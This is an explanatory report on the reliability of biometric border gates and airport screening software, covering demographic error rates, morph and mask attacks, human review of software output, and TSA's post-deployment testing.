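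NIST continues to measure how false match rates differ between demographic groups. For each algorithm, it sets a single threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then compares high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. This is a harder test than pairing people at random, and probably a better model of an impostor who chooses the passport of someone similar.

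In June 2026, Grother presented results for an algorithm that the developer Innovatrics had submitted in March 2023. The false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The overall setting was about 33 times stricter than the Frontex limit of one in 1,000, yet the rate for the Nigerian women was about 14 times that limit. An agency that checks only the overall figure would miss this. Results for one algorithm from 2023 do not describe all current products, so an agency needs the breakdown by demographic group for the software it runs.

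If a face matching system has a high false match rate for elderly Nigerian women, someone else can more easily use one woman's stolen passport at a gate, and she is more likely to be questioned because a watchlist camera wrongly matches her to someone on the list.

When officers search a list of faces, the difference in false matches between groups also depends on who is on the list. Grother gives an example with a list of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group and one in 10 million within the larger, and nobody matches across groups. If officers search for 1,000 people from each group who are not on the list, they get about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger. Adding more people from the smaller group to the list would widen the gap even with the same software.

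False match rates in measured searches also differ between demographic groups. Grother reported tests in which the threshold produced a false match for East European women in about one search in 500. At the same threshold, one algorithm returned a false match for East Asian women in about one search in 16.

Training data may explain part of the differences in false match rates between groups. NIST says these rates can differ when a group is under-represented in the training images, and Grother observes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by changing the training data, but an agency can only choose a better algorithm or raise the threshold, which will send more genuine travellers of every group to an officer.

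### Separating the camera from the algorithm

NIST found that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality, and a badly placed camera can produce what looks like bias in the software. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, while too much light washes out fair skin. A fixed camera photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better lighting or a camera that moves up and down would be a less expensive way to address these problems than retraining the algorithm.

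Frontex requires the gate's camera to cope with a height range of at least 140 to 200 centimetres, and the lighting must not cause reflections on glasses or skin. The image should have at least 90 pixels between the centres of the eyes. The European Commission requires at least 120 pixels between the eyes for images sent to the Entry/Exit System. Frontex also recommends testing the gate in different sunlight, since the light varies with the hour and the season.

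A poor image can make face matching much less reliable. In its guidelines, Frontex recommends that the software also compare the photograph in the passport's chip with the one printed in the passport, because a forger may have replaced the printed picture. The two photographs should be the same, but the software may fail to match them about 10 percent of the time, twice the rate Frontex allows for a live face, because the optical security features printed over the page interfere with the scan.

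Poor images can cause false matches as well as false non-matches. Grother found that false matches increase when a person turns away from the camera, and that comparisons with very small images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can give high scores to two different people. A gate should therefore reject a poor image before comparing it. To find out whether its errors come from the camera or the algorithm, an agency could run the same algorithm at the same threshold on its own gate photographs and on good portraits of the same travellers. The difference between the two results would be due mostly to the camera.

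Old stored photographs cause errors that better cameras and lighting cannot prevent. In a search of 1.6 million border photographs, an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. According to Grother, some other algorithms did much better, and accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60. Comparing a traveller with a single photograph at a gate is an easier task, but the result supports many countries' practice of giving children passports that expire sooner.

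### Masks, replayed images and merged photographs

The tests described so far cover only travellers who show the camera an undisguised face. A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead the system with something else, such as a mask or a picture on a screen. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test software that detects such attacks and uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine travellers that it classifies as attackers.

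Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of fake, for the same reason American rules set a minimum detection rate for each category of explosive. As with bag scanners, 59 trials without a miss rule out an APCER of 5 percent or more, but only for the kind of mask the laboratory used.

At a border with 10,000 travellers a day, a BPCER of 1 percent would wrongly flag 100 genuine people daily and send them to an officer, in addition to those whose faces did not match. This extra work may explain why Frontex recommended fake detection in 2015 but did not require it. It suggested dedicated sensors, software or a video feed for the officer supervising the gates.

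A merged photograph, or morph, is an image that resembles two people. If a passport office accepts one, both people may be able to use the passport. A strict false match limit offers little protection, because the picture does resemble the person at the gate. Countries create this weakness when they let applicants supply their own photographs, and as Grother points out, every other country that accepts the passport then shares the risk.

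NIST tests two kinds of morph detection, and Grother describes quite different results for them. The first uses only the suspect image, which is usually all a passport office has. Software can do well at this if it was trained on morphs made with the same tool, but it does poorly with tools that were not used in its training. This is a serious limitation, since the attacker chooses the tool. The second kind, which is possible at the border, also uses a live photograph of the traveller. It generalises better because the software can compare identities and does not have to rely on traces that a particular tool leaves in the image.

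A border gate already takes a live photograph, so it is a natural place to check passports for morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces. False alarms would still be a problem. Suppose one passport in 100,000 contains a morph and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary passports (both figures are invented). Officers would have to examine about 1,000 genuine passports for each morph, and they are also unreliable at comparing unfamiliar faces. Taking passport photographs at the passport office would prevent most of these attacks more cheaply, but a country cannot require this of other countries whose passports it accepts.

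### From the laboratory to the gate

NIST tests algorithms on stored photographs, so its results leave out travellers who never reach the comparison stage, for example because they look at the wrong screen until time runs out or their passport chip is damaged. The US Department of Homeland Security has tried to address this with technology demonstrations, in which volunteers use biometric equipment under controlled but realistic conditions. Researchers can then count both the people whose faces the camera failed to capture and those the algorithm failed to match. Volunteers who know they are being tested may still behave differently from tired passengers with children and luggage.

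Frontex's section on fingerprints shows how capture failures and matching errors add up. It allows the algorithm a false non-match rate of 3 percent and expects the sensor to fail to get a usable print from up to another 3 percent of travellers. At those limits, the system would refuse nearly 6 percent of genuine travellers, about twice what a test of the algorithm alone would show. A face camera avoids the problem of worn fingertips, but its capture failures also add to the algorithm's matching errors.

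Frontex tells agencies not to rely only on a supplier's performance figures or default settings, and to check error rates in operation at least periodically, for example once a year. It describes a way to do this without staging fraud. The system keeps the chip photographs of the last ten travellers and compares each new live face with them. Each comparison involves two different people, so every match is false. Frontex recommends at least 30,000 comparisons, which takes about 3,000 travellers. A gate with a false match rate exactly at the 0.1 percent limit would then produce about 30 false matches, though chance alone could easily make it 20 or 40.

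People who arrive together often come from the same flight or family, so they may look more alike than random pairs in a laboratory do. That probably makes the test slightly more realistic. But each traveller's ten comparisons all use the same live photograph, so the 30,000 trials provide somewhat less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would.

The European Commission requires similar measurements for the Entry/Exit System. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, must carry them out at least monthly on a representative sample of real travellers. To measure false matches, the system compares a traveller with randomly selected records of other people. To measure false non-matches, it compares the traveller with their own record, if somebody has confirmed their identity by other means. The Commission calls these comparisons only "assumed" to be genuine, because some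 may involve an impostor.

The hardest part of testing is measuring how often gates admit real impostors. When a gate admits one, its records show an ordinary successful crossing, so a high acceptance rate does not show that the gate is secure. Comparisons with other travellers' photographs estimate how often a stranger would match by accident. The false match rate for impostors who choose the passport of someone who looks like them remains unknown unless officials test it deliberately.

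The Commission's monitoring rules do not require eu-LISA to publish its monthly results. A refusal rate alone would not help outsiders much in judging the algorithm. A gate that refused 6 percent of travellers would look poor beside the 1 percent in NIST's tests, but the algorithm might be performing exactly as it did in the laboratory. Outsiders would also need to know how many refusals came from unreadable chips, how many from faces the camera never captured properly, and how many from scores below the threshold.

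## What human oversight can and cannot do

When a border gate refuses a traveller or software flags a bag, an officer decides what happens next. That makes the software's errors easier to accept, and Holden and colleagues include "human-in-the-loop oversight" among the ways to reduce the risks of AI at airports. The phrase covers two different jobs. A human in the loop reviews a single output, such as an alarm, before anyone acts on it. Oversight means that, for as long as the system is in use, somebody has the authority to change or stop it, the information to know when to do so, and enough time to act.

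A screener who resolves 200 alarms in a shift is in the loop, but if she notices that the software keeps missing ceramic knives, she may have no right to switch it off and nobody to report it to. Staff worked beside Europe's C3 scanners throughout, but they could hardly have discovered that the scanners were unreliable on large bottles, because they never learned what was in the bottles the scanners cleared. Laboratories confirmed that weakness, and the Commission had the power to restrict every scanner at once.

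However, most human involvement at checkpoints and borders is of the first kind, so it matters a great deal how well people review software output. Psychologists have tested this with bags and faces.

### Why people miss rare threats

In a typical search experiment, volunteers look through images for a target, such as a weapon in an artificial bag, and half of the images contain one. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues cut the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects TSA officers.

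People might miss rare targets because they see them less well, or because they want more evidence before they raise an alarm. Similarly, a scanner's detection rate can fall because its ROC curve gets worse or because its operator raises the threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two explanations for human misses. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. According to a leading theory, people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

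A screener's threshold for flagging a bag drifts upwards as she sees one harmless bag after another, and this is not simply carelessness. The rule for setting a scanner's threshold also raises it when threats become rarer, but that rule weighs rarity against the harm of a miss. Nobody makes that calculation for a screener, and no official has to approve the change in her threshold, as they would for a machine's.

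The size of the effect at a real checkpoint is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. Screeners rarely find out what was in a bag they cleared, so those experiments may overstate the effect. But experiments may also understate it, because the shift grew as targets became rarer. Most used target rates of 2 to 5 percent, while a screener may never see a real bomb in her career. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The direction of the effect is well established, but these experiments can't be used to determine a checkpoint's miss rate.

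The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they mainly made people more willing to report a target.

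### Comparing a stranger with a photograph

People recognise friends and relatives easily, even in bad photographs, and tend to assume that they can match strangers just as well. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of this ability at the Sydney passport office during a normal working day. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students approached with numbered cards. An officer typed in the number, saw a photograph for up to ten seconds, and decided whether it showed the student. About half the photographs showed somebody else.

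The officers wrongly rejected 6 percent of the valid photographs (the false non-match rate) and wrongly accepted 14 percent of the false ones (the false match rate). Their false match rate was 140 times the limit that Frontex sets for a border gate. The comparison isn't exact, because the false photographs showed the most similar student available, while software tests usually pair strangers at random. But real checks can be harder than this test. The students were chosen from a pool of only about 17 people of each sex, and a real impostor can search for a better likeness. The valid photographs were also only a few days old, while a real passport photograph may be nine years old.

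Officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but length of service did not predict accuracy. White and colleagues later gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs taken some years apart. The officers took longer but were no more accurate overall. Both groups were right on 89 percent of the pairs that showed two different people and only 71 percent of the pairs that showed the same person. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they seldom learn whether a decision was correct. However, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that passport officers in a German study did better than novices, although those with longer service did worse.

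About half of the photographs White's officers checked were false, whereas border officers see a false one very rarely. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed 25 percent of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when these are rare. Long shifts make errors more likely. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* notes, in a review of earlier work, that people become much less accurate on mismatched pairs over a single long session, and *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither enforced rest nor moving people between desks kept accuracy up.

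These figures matter most where an officer takes over from a machine. Suppose a border gate wrongly accepts 0.1 percent of impostors and sends everyone it refuses to an officer. If the officer compares the same two faces and accepts 14 percent of the impostors the gate refused, the border as a whole admits 14.1 percent of impostors, almost all of them through the officer. The example is harsh, since a border officer can also ask questions, inspect the passport and check databases, and knows that the gate refused the traveller. But nearly everyone the gate refuses is a genuine traveller with a bad photograph. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, warn that officers may get used to explaining away refusals and overruling them.

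Whoever resolves the refusals therefore needs evidence other than another look at the face. Fingerprints would work, or a few questions that only the passport's owner could easily answer.

Reviewing the results of a search is harder still. Passport offices use software that searches a database for faces similar to each applicant's and returns a short list, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, officers who checked 60 such lists a day did no better than students, who made errors on more than half of the lists. A guard who reviews matches from a watchlist camera has a similar task, usually with a poorer image and less time.

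Choosing people for their skill at recognising faces helps more than giving the same people more practice. White and colleagues found that, on a test where guessing would score 50 percent, some officers made no mistakes while others scored below 70 percent. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a list-checking test on which students were right 46 percent of the time, forensic examiners 69 percent, and seven people chosen for exceptional face recognition 76 percent. An agency could test its staff and put the best at the desks where travellers go after a refusal, though even the best group in that study was wrong on about one list in four.

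### How software's answer changes the officer's

An officer at a document check judges a face while the screen shows whether the software found a match. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the software's result too readily.

Howard and colleagues measured how a suggested answer affects people's face matching, using 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, of whom 343 remained in the analysis. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. The researchers had assigned the labels, marking each pair "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

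| What volunteers were told | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers were more likely to accept an impostor when a pair of faces was labelled "same person". They were still looking at the faces, because they could tell matched pairs from mismatched ones about as well as before, but they needed less evidence to decide that two faces matched. People's thresholds also shift when targets are rare. At a border, both effects would make officers more likely to accept an impostor, because impostors are rare and the software shows the officer a match when it wrongly accepts one. The labels had the same influence whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people.

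A face recognition algorithm's decision influences people more when the faces are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this when the people in the photographs wore masks (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). An officer therefore depends more on the software in cases where she is less able to check it.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 online participants on 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face matching system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system would be right 92.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 percent alone to 78.9 percent with its help, but they would have scored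 92.3 percent by copying all of the system's answers.

Participants gave about 2,100 wrong final answers in total. The system was wrong only 774 times, so at least 1,300 of those errors were on pairs it had got right. But on the six pairs it got wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 31 to 45 percent of its initial level after they saw the system's answer. They switched mostly because they doubted their own answers. Those who had been guessing changed to the system's answer on 30 percent of the pairs it got right and 33 percent of those it got wrong.

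Hua and colleagues tested members of the public with no special training, who had to answer after the faces had disappeared. Border staff work in better conditions in some respects, though passport control may have a target of only 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Hua and colleagues note that people who screen luggage with an automated aid have also performed worse than the aid alone.

Telling people that the software is excellent does not solve this. Mueller and colleagues used a real algorithm that was right about all 160 pairs in their test, only 16 of which were mismatched, and told participants that it had exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy on similar tests. No participant matched its perfect score. Some saw only its decision, and others saw its similarity score. Accuracy was the same in both groups, but those who saw only the decision were more biased towards answering "match" and were overconfident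 about difficult pairs. Showing the score therefore seems sensible, provided that someone explains the scale. Mueller and colleagues did so after converting the scores so that the threshold was 0.5.

Officers do much that average accuracy on photographs does not measure, so these results alone do not justify removing them altogether. Howard and colleagues point out that people can recognise when face matching is the wrong tool and can deal with the traveller when it fails. Officers may also notice suspicious behaviour, or a mask that the camera accepted. Some algorithm errors are obvious to a person, although Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the same pairs of faces tend to be difficult for both people and algorithms.

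The officer's and the software's judgements are better kept separate until each is complete. Howard and colleagues describe a procedure in which a forensic examiner decides without seeing the algorithm's result and a third party combines the two. They cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues as showing that this improves accuracy. Forensic examiners may have weeks for a case, so the result does not transfer directly to a border queue. A border agency could still ask officers to record their own answer before seeing the software's, and send the traveller for a further check whenever the two differ. Hua's participants also recorded their own answer first, but went wrong when they then decided for themselves whether to keep it.

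### Fictional threats in real bags

Bag screeners face the same rarity problem as border officers, but airports have a tool that makes threats seem more common. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know whether the threat is real. If she reports it, the system tells her it was fake, and if she clears the bag, the system tells her she missed it. If an airport inserted a threat into one image in 50 (an invented figure), a screener who checks 200 bags an hour would see four inserted threats an hour, although she may never see a real bomb.

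Threat image projection resembles the one remedy that worked for Wolfe's team, since it adds targets and gives feedback on them. This feedback is probably useful because it concerns images that contain a threat. In the experiments where feedback made the low-prevalence effect worse, people were mostly told that they had been right to report nothing. According to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020), which extends the method to computed tomography, research has shown that threat image projection improves screeners' attention and detection.

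Inserting extra targets may not be the best use of staff time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a similar idea for mammograms and found that screeners detected no more with extra targets than when two people screened each image. Pairs also have limits. Wolfe's searchers gained nothing by working together, and Howard and colleagues cite a face matching study in which pairs did no better than their stronger member. The EU requires two people to confirm certain face identifications in the hope that the second will catch what the first missed.

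Threat image projection also records how often each screener finds a known threat, information that airports otherwise lack. Because of EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who score below a minimum and require them to pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88 percent at one European airport. A single screener's score is less certain. If a screener with a true detection rate of 88 percent saw 100 fictional threats, chance alone could put her score anywhere from about 82 to 94 percent.

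The score is a poor measure of a screener's skill if the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from the airport's machines. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. A gun might pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65 percent of the images of trays of loose items but only 8 percent of the images of bags. A screener may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, which would raise her score without improving security.

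Even realistic pictures test only the threats in the library, so an airport has to add new ones as attackers change their methods.

### Letting screeners see only the alarms

Alarm-only viewing deals with the rarity of prohibited items differently, by showing screeners only the images that software has flagged. European Commission rules, as amended in 2023, allow this for some equipment. A screener must still view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine, but APID software can analyse images from an EDS scanner instead.

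The screener resolves an APID alarm, for a suspected knife or gun, to her own satisfaction, and she may be able to do so from the image. But an explosives alarm from the scanner needs a second screening method, such as a hand search or a test for traces of explosive. If the airport installed the scanner before July 2023 and uses it without APID software, the screener may instead clear an explosives alarm on her own judgement, unless she cannot tell what the object is.

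The United States has begun to test the same procedure under the name "image on alarm only". SeeTrue (2026) announced in June that TSA and the Transportation Security Laboratory had demonstrated its software with a computed tomography scanner at Nashville International Airport, in what the company calls a field operational assessment. The Nashville test followed a laboratory evaluation, which began under an agreement in May 2023, and a demonstration at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas.

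The announcement gives the aims of the Nashville trial, efficiency and security, but no results. It does not mention how many bags the software cleared, how many alarms it raised, or whether officers also looked at the images it cleared. If officers viewed every image during the trial, TSA could count the banned items they would have missed by viewing only the images that raised alarms. Otherwise, the trial could show that queues moved faster but very little about what the software missed.

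Alarm-only viewing will not make real threats common. In the earlier example of one threat per million bags, the screener would still find only one real threat in about 52,600 alarms. That is 19 times the rate among all bags, but still far below the rates in most laboratory studies. Airports would therefore still need threat image projection, but the system would have to add a fictional alarm to each fictional threat so that a screener views the image. The screener's score would then measure how well she judges alarms, and no longer how well she finds weapons that the software has missed.

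### What a second pair of eyes adds

Whether airports lose much by not viewing the other images depends on how often a screener would catch what the software missed. In the invented example used earlier, software misses 5 percent of threats and a screener who views every image misses 20 percent, so 1 percent pass both if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, with a correlation of r between a miss by one and a miss by the other, the probability that a threat passes both becomes

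0.05 × 0.20 + r × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.80)

The square root is about 0.087, so with a correlation of 0.3, 3.6 percent of threats get past both the screener and the software. The screener still finds 80 percent of all threats, but only about 28 percent of those the software missed. Some correlation is likely, because the same things make a bag difficult for both. A weapon turned end-on or buried in clutter is hard for a person to recognise, and clutter also distorts the measurements the software relies on. No public study appears to give the correlation for APID software.

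Under alarm-only viewing, the screener cannot rescue any of the 5 percent that the software misses. She may also wrongly clear some true alarms. If she clears 5 percent of them, the total miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

or 9.75 percent. It would be unfair to set this beside the 1 percent for full viewing, however, because that figure assumes that nobody ever dismisses a true alarm. A screener who views every image can make that mistake too. The table applies the same assumption to each procedure.

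| Illustrative procedure | Missed if no true alarm is wrongly cleared | Missed if 5% of the software's true alarms are wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Screener views every image, independent errors | 1% | 5.75% |
| Screener views every image, correlation of 0.3 | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Alarm-only viewing | 5% | 9.75% |

With independent errors, alarm-only viewing costs four percentage points of detection. With a correlation of 0.3, it costs only 1.4 points.

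Supporters of alarm-only viewing can reply that even this comparison overestimates the screener. The 20 percent miss rate is meant to describe someone who views every image for hours and almost never sees a real threat. If fatigue and the rarity of threats left her able to catch only a tenth of what the software missed, viewing every image would reduce misses from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, before counting any errors with alarms. At American volumes, screeners would view about 5.5 million extra images a day for that reduction.

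Staff could also use the time saved to handle alarms better. If software flags one bag in twenty, the same staff can spend twenty times as long on each flagged image. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, alarm-only viewing breaks even if the extra time reduces the share of true alarms wrongly cleared from 5 percent to about 3.5 percent, which looks achievable. If the errors were independent, the share would have to fall to 0.8 percent, which looks much harder. An airport choosing between the procedures should therefore measure the overlap between human and software errors before debating the detection rate of either.

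Physical search also changes the result. If officers open every flagged bag and find 99 percent of the threats in them, alarm-only viewing misses about 6 percent of all threats instead of 9.75 percent. The EU's requirement for a second screening method after an explosives alarm therefore makes sense. It prevents a screener from dismissing a bomb because it looks like a block of cheese, but each false alarm takes longer to resolve.

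These figures are all averages, and an attacker may know of an object that the software always misses. Under alarm-only viewing, nobody would look at his bag. If a screener also views the image, the attacker has to get past a person whose weaknesses he hasn't been able to study in the same way. Airports could keep part of this protection by sending a random sample of cleared images to screeners. If they sent one in twenty, the attacker would face only a small risk, but the sample would also help show what the software misses. If the software missed 350 guns a year in the United States, the sample would include 17 or 18 of them, and screeners who caught 80 percent would find about 14. These would be real threats that the software had missed, which laboratory tests can't provide.

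### When oversight is more than nominal

An officer who approves everything the software recommends slows the process and can be blamed for mistakes, but adds little security. It is hard to tell from the records whether officers are doing this. If they overrule the software once in 10,000 decisions, the software may be excellent or they may have stopped checking.

An agency can test whether officers catch the software's errors by planting cases in which it knows the software's answer is wrong. At a document check, it can show the officer a "match" for two different people. In a bag lane, it can show a fictional weapon without an alarm or, under alarm-only viewing, an alarm on a real weapon that looks harmless at first glance. If officers catch all of 59 planted errors, the agency can rule out a miss rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. The agency should also plant cases in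 which the software's answer is correct but looks doubtful, because Hua's participants lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

The reviewer also needs evidence the software did not have, such as a physical search, a fingerprint, a second camera angle, or her own judgement recorded before she sees the result. Without it, she is likely to repeat some of the software's mistakes and to be swayed by its answer in the remaining cases. She needs time as well, which depends more on staffing than on her skill. A screener who knows that each search holds up a hundred passengers has a strong reason not to use her formal authority. An agency that takes her role seriously would open enough lanes to allow time for a proper review, and would not count a false alarm against her if her reasons were sound.

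Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the cases that reach her. Someone senior to the lane staff has to look for the impostors and threats that the software let through, with access to the planted cases, the random samples and officers' reasons for overruling the software. That person must also be able to raise the threshold at a gate, order screeners to view every image again, or take the software out of use, without first having to persuade the department that bought it.

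## Keeping performance after deployment: retesting, covert tests, updates and outages

Airports use a scanner for years after a single laboratory test. Over that time, parts wear out, developers replace the software and passengers start to pack different things, so the test result becomes weaker evidence of what the machine can still detect. A 2019 GAO audit found that TSA could not reliably tell whether machines at American airports still met the requirements they had passed before purchase, because neither of the checks it relied on measured detection after installation.

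### What certification and calibration left out

Certification, the first check, relies on laboratory tests done before TSA buys a model. Those tests can't show how another unit of that model performs after several years at a busy checkpoint.

The second was calibration, which officers carry out at the airport. For an explosive detection system, an officer sends a kit containing items of various densities through the scanner and confirms that they appear correctly on the monitor. This test shows whether the scanner is at least minimally working, but according to GAO, a scanner can pass even after its ability to detect explosives has declined.

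In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security removed a sample of explosives trace detectors (which look for residue on swabs) and bottled liquid scanners from airports and tested them in a laboratory. Some units of both kinds no longer met the requirements for detection, false alarms or both. One trace detector had a detection rate much lower than required. GAO does not give the number of units in the sample, so the results don't show how common the problem was.

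TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and tightened their controls on it. But TSA still did not test the machines afterwards, so it could not tell whether the tighter controls had worked.

The officials had some reasonable objections to more testing. Nobody can safely bring live explosives into a terminal, and moving a body scanner to a laboratory is impractical. But trace detectors are small enough to move, as the 2015 sample showed. The officials also argued that other layers of security would catch what one machine missed. That argument is weaker because the same poor maintenance could affect several layers at once.

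### The slow response to the audit

GAO made five recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. TSA soon updated its guidance on detection standards and later showed that it was documenting the tests behind them, so GAO closed those two recommendations. A third, about explaining how risk affects which airports receive equipment first, was still open in 2026. In the other two, GAO asked TSA to develop and then carry out a process for checking detection after deployment.

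A TSA policy issued in April 2020 calls for a first review six to twelve months after a technology enters initial operation, followed by periodic reviews. A revision in December 2023 set the interval between periodic reviews at two to three years, although managers can choose a different one if they justify it and get approval. If a fault appears at a random moment between two tests three years apart, and nothing else reveals it, the machine will run with that fault for 18 months on average.

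In the reviews, TSA tests the parts of the "detection chain" rather than detection itself. For a computed tomography scanner, this includes measuring image quality. If the images are as good as they were when the laboratory tested real explosives, the same software should still recognise explosives. In its October 2023 testimony, GAO accepted this method provided that TSA links the image measurements to laboratory results with live explosives and knows how far image quality can fall before detection gets worse. Otherwise, a tester who found that a scanner's images had become noisier would not know whether the scanner would now miss a bomb.

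By May 2023, TSA had provided two post-implementation reviews and one periodic review. GAO called this notable progress but remained concerned about the amount of test data and the lack of specific test plans for body scanners and computed tomography scanners. TSA officials said limited resources would delay reviews of the remaining technologies.

GAO has since closed its recommendation to develop a process, but lists its recommendation to carry out that process as partially addressed. In February 2026, TSA said it had carried out an image quality test on body scanners in airports and had a plan for measuring degradation in computed tomography scanners. It promised to send the results, which GAO still had to assess. More than six years after the audit, TSA had not yet shown GAO that the machines it uses most still detect what they should.

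### Looking for misses that leave no record

Officers can record the cause of a false alarm, but nobody records a missed knife unless it turns up later. Airports therefore have to estimate their misses indirectly.

A software update could make body scanners raise many more false alarms on one group of passengers while the average alarm rate stayed steady. In 2022, GAO reported that TSA had not collected data on which passengers its scanners sent for extra screening most often. Officers in all 12 of GAO's discussion groups had seen the machines raise frequent alarms on certain passengers, including transgender people, people wearing religious headwear and people with certain hairstyles.

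A fall in alarms can also be a sign that a scanner is missing more threats. The invented scanner used earlier detects 95 percent of threats and flags 5 percent of harmless bags. Suppose a worn part lowers every score by 0.3 standard deviations. The false alarm rate falls to 2.6 percent, but detection falls to 91 percent, so the miss rate almost doubles. In a lane that screens 3,000 bags a day, false alarms would drop from about 150 to 78. Ordinary daily variation is about 12 in either direction, so the change would be obvious on the first day. Staff might welcome the shorter queue, but an airport should investigate an unexplained fall in alarms as promptly as a rise.

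When software gives every bag a score, engineers can compare the distribution of scores with that of an earlier period and notice a small shift before many alarms appear or disappear. The scores may shift because the X-ray source has aged, or because passengers are carrying coats and presents in December. If the scores for a standard test piece have shifted too, the machine has probably changed; if they have not, the likely cause is the bags.

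Neither method would reveal a new kind of threat. If attackers switch to an explosive the software was not trained to recognise, ordinary passengers' bags and the test piece will still produce the same scores as before.

Re-reading a random sample of cleared images gives more direct evidence. In the earlier example, readers checked one cleared image in twenty and found about 14 of the 350 guns that the software missed each year. If the software got worse and began to miss 700 a year, readers would find about 14 guns in six months instead of seven. An analyst would need those six months of results to be reasonably confident that the increase was not chance. At American volumes, readers would have to check about 273,000 images a day, which would take roughly 170 full shifts at 200 images an hour.

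Readers would find more misses per hour if they concentrated on images that scored just below the threshold. They would still need some random images, because software can give a very low score to a real weapon. A sample large enough to detect a change in missed guns within months would probably never contain a bomb.

Face matching at American checkpoints has a similar gap. In a 15 September 2026 report on TSA's CAT-2 units, an inspector general questioned whether the agency could show how effective its identity checks were, according to Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion*.

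### Covert tests

In a covert test, officials try to carry a simulated weapon or bomb through a checkpoint without warning the staff. This tests the machine, the officer and the procedure together, and can reveal problems that a laboratory test would leave out, such as an officer letting a passenger through despite an alarm because the queue is long. The officials also know when the simulated threat reached the checkpoint, so they can record a miss that would otherwise go unnoticed.

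The best-known American tests were in 2015, when John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, found serious weaknesses at checkpoints. He told a House subcommittee that the results were "not a surprise" to his office or to TSA. TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, so the agency had evidence of the problem before the outside tests put pressure on it to act. The department and TSA then formed a team to address the weaknesses, and its response included the laboratory tests of the worn trace detectors and liquid scanners.

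The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017 and reported weaknesses in both the equipment and how officers did their jobs, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening*. The full report is classified. An unnamed source told ABC News that the failure rate was about 80 percent, and International Airport Review repeated the leaked figure, but it is not an official result.

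Even if the leaked figure is right, its precision depends heavily on the number of attempts. If screening had missed 16 of 20 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly lie between 56 and 94 percent. Testers also know how checkpoints work and may choose items and hiding places that they expect to succeed, so their results are closer to what a well-informed attacker would achieve than to the average detection rate a laboratory measures. For the same reason, a rise in the failure rate from one year to the next may reflect harder tests rather than worse screening, unless testers repeat some of the same attempts.

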